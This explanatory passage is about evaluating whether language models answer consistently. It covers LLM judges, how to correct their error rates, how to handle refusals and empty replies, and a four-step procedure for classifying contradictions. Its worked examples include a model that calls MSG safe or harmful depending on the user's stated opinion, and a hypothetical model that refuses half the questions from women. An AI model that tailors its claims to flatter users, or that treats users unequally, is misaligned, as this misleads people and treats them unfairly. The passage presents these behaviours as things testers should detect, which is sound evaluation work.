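Many newer studies ask a language model whether two texts mean the same thing. People need to check these judgements, but Novikova and colleagues found that most of the consistency studies they surveyed used only automatic measures.

Automatic checks agree with human judgment to varying degrees. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, five people judged 1,072 pairs of question wordings and agreed with the automatic filter on 97–98% of them. The automatic judge in *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026) had a harder task, scoring lists of five replies by how well their meanings agreed. It gave the same score as two experts for only 66 of 100 lists, but came within one point for 91. Such a judge may be good enough for an average over many questions but unreliable on a single question.

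The judge also adds noise, which a tester can measure by having it grade the same texts again. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 grade 774 agent runs eight times each. All eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the runs, and a single verdict matched the most common verdict for that run 97.7% of the time.

A judge can be consistent and still be wrong. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, clearer grading instructions made model judges agree more with each other, but not more with people. Test designers also need to check that paraphrased prompts mean the same thing. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark in which one paraphrase reversed the meaning of the answers, so judges that understood both prompts correctly looked inconsistent.

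Even a fairly accurate judge can mislead if contradictions are rare. Suppose 2% of the pairs are contradictory, and the judge detects 90% of these but also flags 5% of the others. It will flag 0.90 × 2% + 0.05 × 98% = 6.7% of all pairs, and almost three quarters of the flagged pairs will be fine. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the judge's two error rates from a sample that people have also labelled, then corrects the total:

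corrected rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example this gives (0.067 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 2%. The error rates may differ between one model's answers and another's, perhaps because one model writes longer answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that using the same error rates for two models can make the worse one look better. People should therefore label some pairs from every model being compared, and preferably from every setting.

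### Hedges, refusals and empty answers

Some replies are neither "yes" nor "no". "MSG is probably safe" is weaker than "MSG is safe" but doesn't contradict it, and a refusal or an empty reply contains no claim about MSG at all. Scoring every reply as "yes" or "no" will therefore produce some false contradictions and miss some real ones.

More categories help only if they affect the score differently. *Hermit Kingdom Through the Lens of Multiple Perspectives* (2025), a study of models' answers about North Korea, asks each question five times and labels every reply as true, false, uncertain or a refusal. Its consistency score depends on how many different labels occur, regardless of how often each one does. Four "true" replies and one refusal therefore score the same as three "true" and two "false", although only the second set contains a contradiction. The researchers chose this score because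 a single refusal can strongly affect how a user sees the model. That is a fair reason when measuring user experience, but the score doesn't show how often a model contradicts itself.

Empty answers can make a model look more consistent. Suppose a model returns nothing 80% of the time and otherwise says "yes" or "no" with equal probability. If a program counts empty replies as answers, two replies match with probability 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66, but only half of the pairs with two real answers match. This effect made weaker models look steadier than GPT-4 in the study of reversed questions. In one test by Feng and colleagues, 82% of Claude Haiku's outputs were invalid, and they analysed that result separately.

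Deleting refusals and invalid outputs can hide unequal treatment. If a model answers every question from men and refuses half of those from women, a tester who drops the refusals may find perfect agreement and miss the difference. It is better to report the rates of refusals and invalid outputs in each setting, alongside the agreement among real answers. Bellibatlu and colleagues record refusals separately from replies that their program couldn't read.

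Sometimes missing answers are the tester's fault. In a pilot for *Agreement Without Alignment*, a 64-token limit cut off 9 of 90 outputs from the Opus judge because its reasoning had used up the tokens. The researchers raised the limit to 512 before the main evaluation. A tester who hadn't read the outputs might have blamed the model for the missing answers.

### From two answers to a verdict

To classify a pair of differing replies, a tester can work through four steps:

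1. Write out what each reply claims, including the time, place, person, standard and evidence it depends on. If the records don't show enough, the result is *undetermined*.
2. List what differed between the two inputs, and ask whether it justifies a change in this direction and of about this size. If it does, the change is a *proper response*, even if one of the claims is false. If this depends on an unsettled question, such as whether family members should come before strangers, the result is *undetermined*.
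3. If nothing justifies the change, ask whether both claims can be right. If they can't, the result is a *contradiction*. If they can, or if one reply makes no claim, it is *instability*.
4. Repeat both inputs to find out whether the variable or chance was responsible. With too few repeats, the cause remains unknown even if the classification is clear.

A contradiction is also an inconsistency if the speaker that the tester chose beforehand endorses both claims.

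The replies to the two users who asked about MSG contradict each other. Both replies concern people in general, so "safe" and "harmful" can't both be right. The inputs differ only in the opinion each user expressed, and neither opinion justifies a change of verdict under the earlier assumptions about the model's confidence and the users' reliability.

The tester then collects 100 replies to each message. MSG is called safe in 92 replies to the first message and 35 replies to the second. The difference of 0.57 is about ten standard errors, which rules out chance. The particular wording could still explain it, so the tester should also phrase each opinion in other ways. If the company's assistant is the speaker and states both claims as fact, it is inconsistent.

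A tester who had only two screenshots from strangers could not get past the first step, because the second user might have mentioned a doctor's advice earlier in the session, or the company might have updated the model between the two replies.

In the server crash case, by contrast, the changed answer is a proper response, because the log that the user added before Friday's answer is strong evidence that the update was not the cause. Repeating Friday's input is still useful, because if half of the replies still blamed the update, the chatbot would be contradicting itself on the same evidence.

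The model that names Albania or Bulgaria as a neighbour of Greece, depending on the wording, is unstable, but this is harmless because both answers are correct. If the question had been which country has the longest land border with Greece, the same two answers would have been a contradiction, because only Bulgaria is correct.
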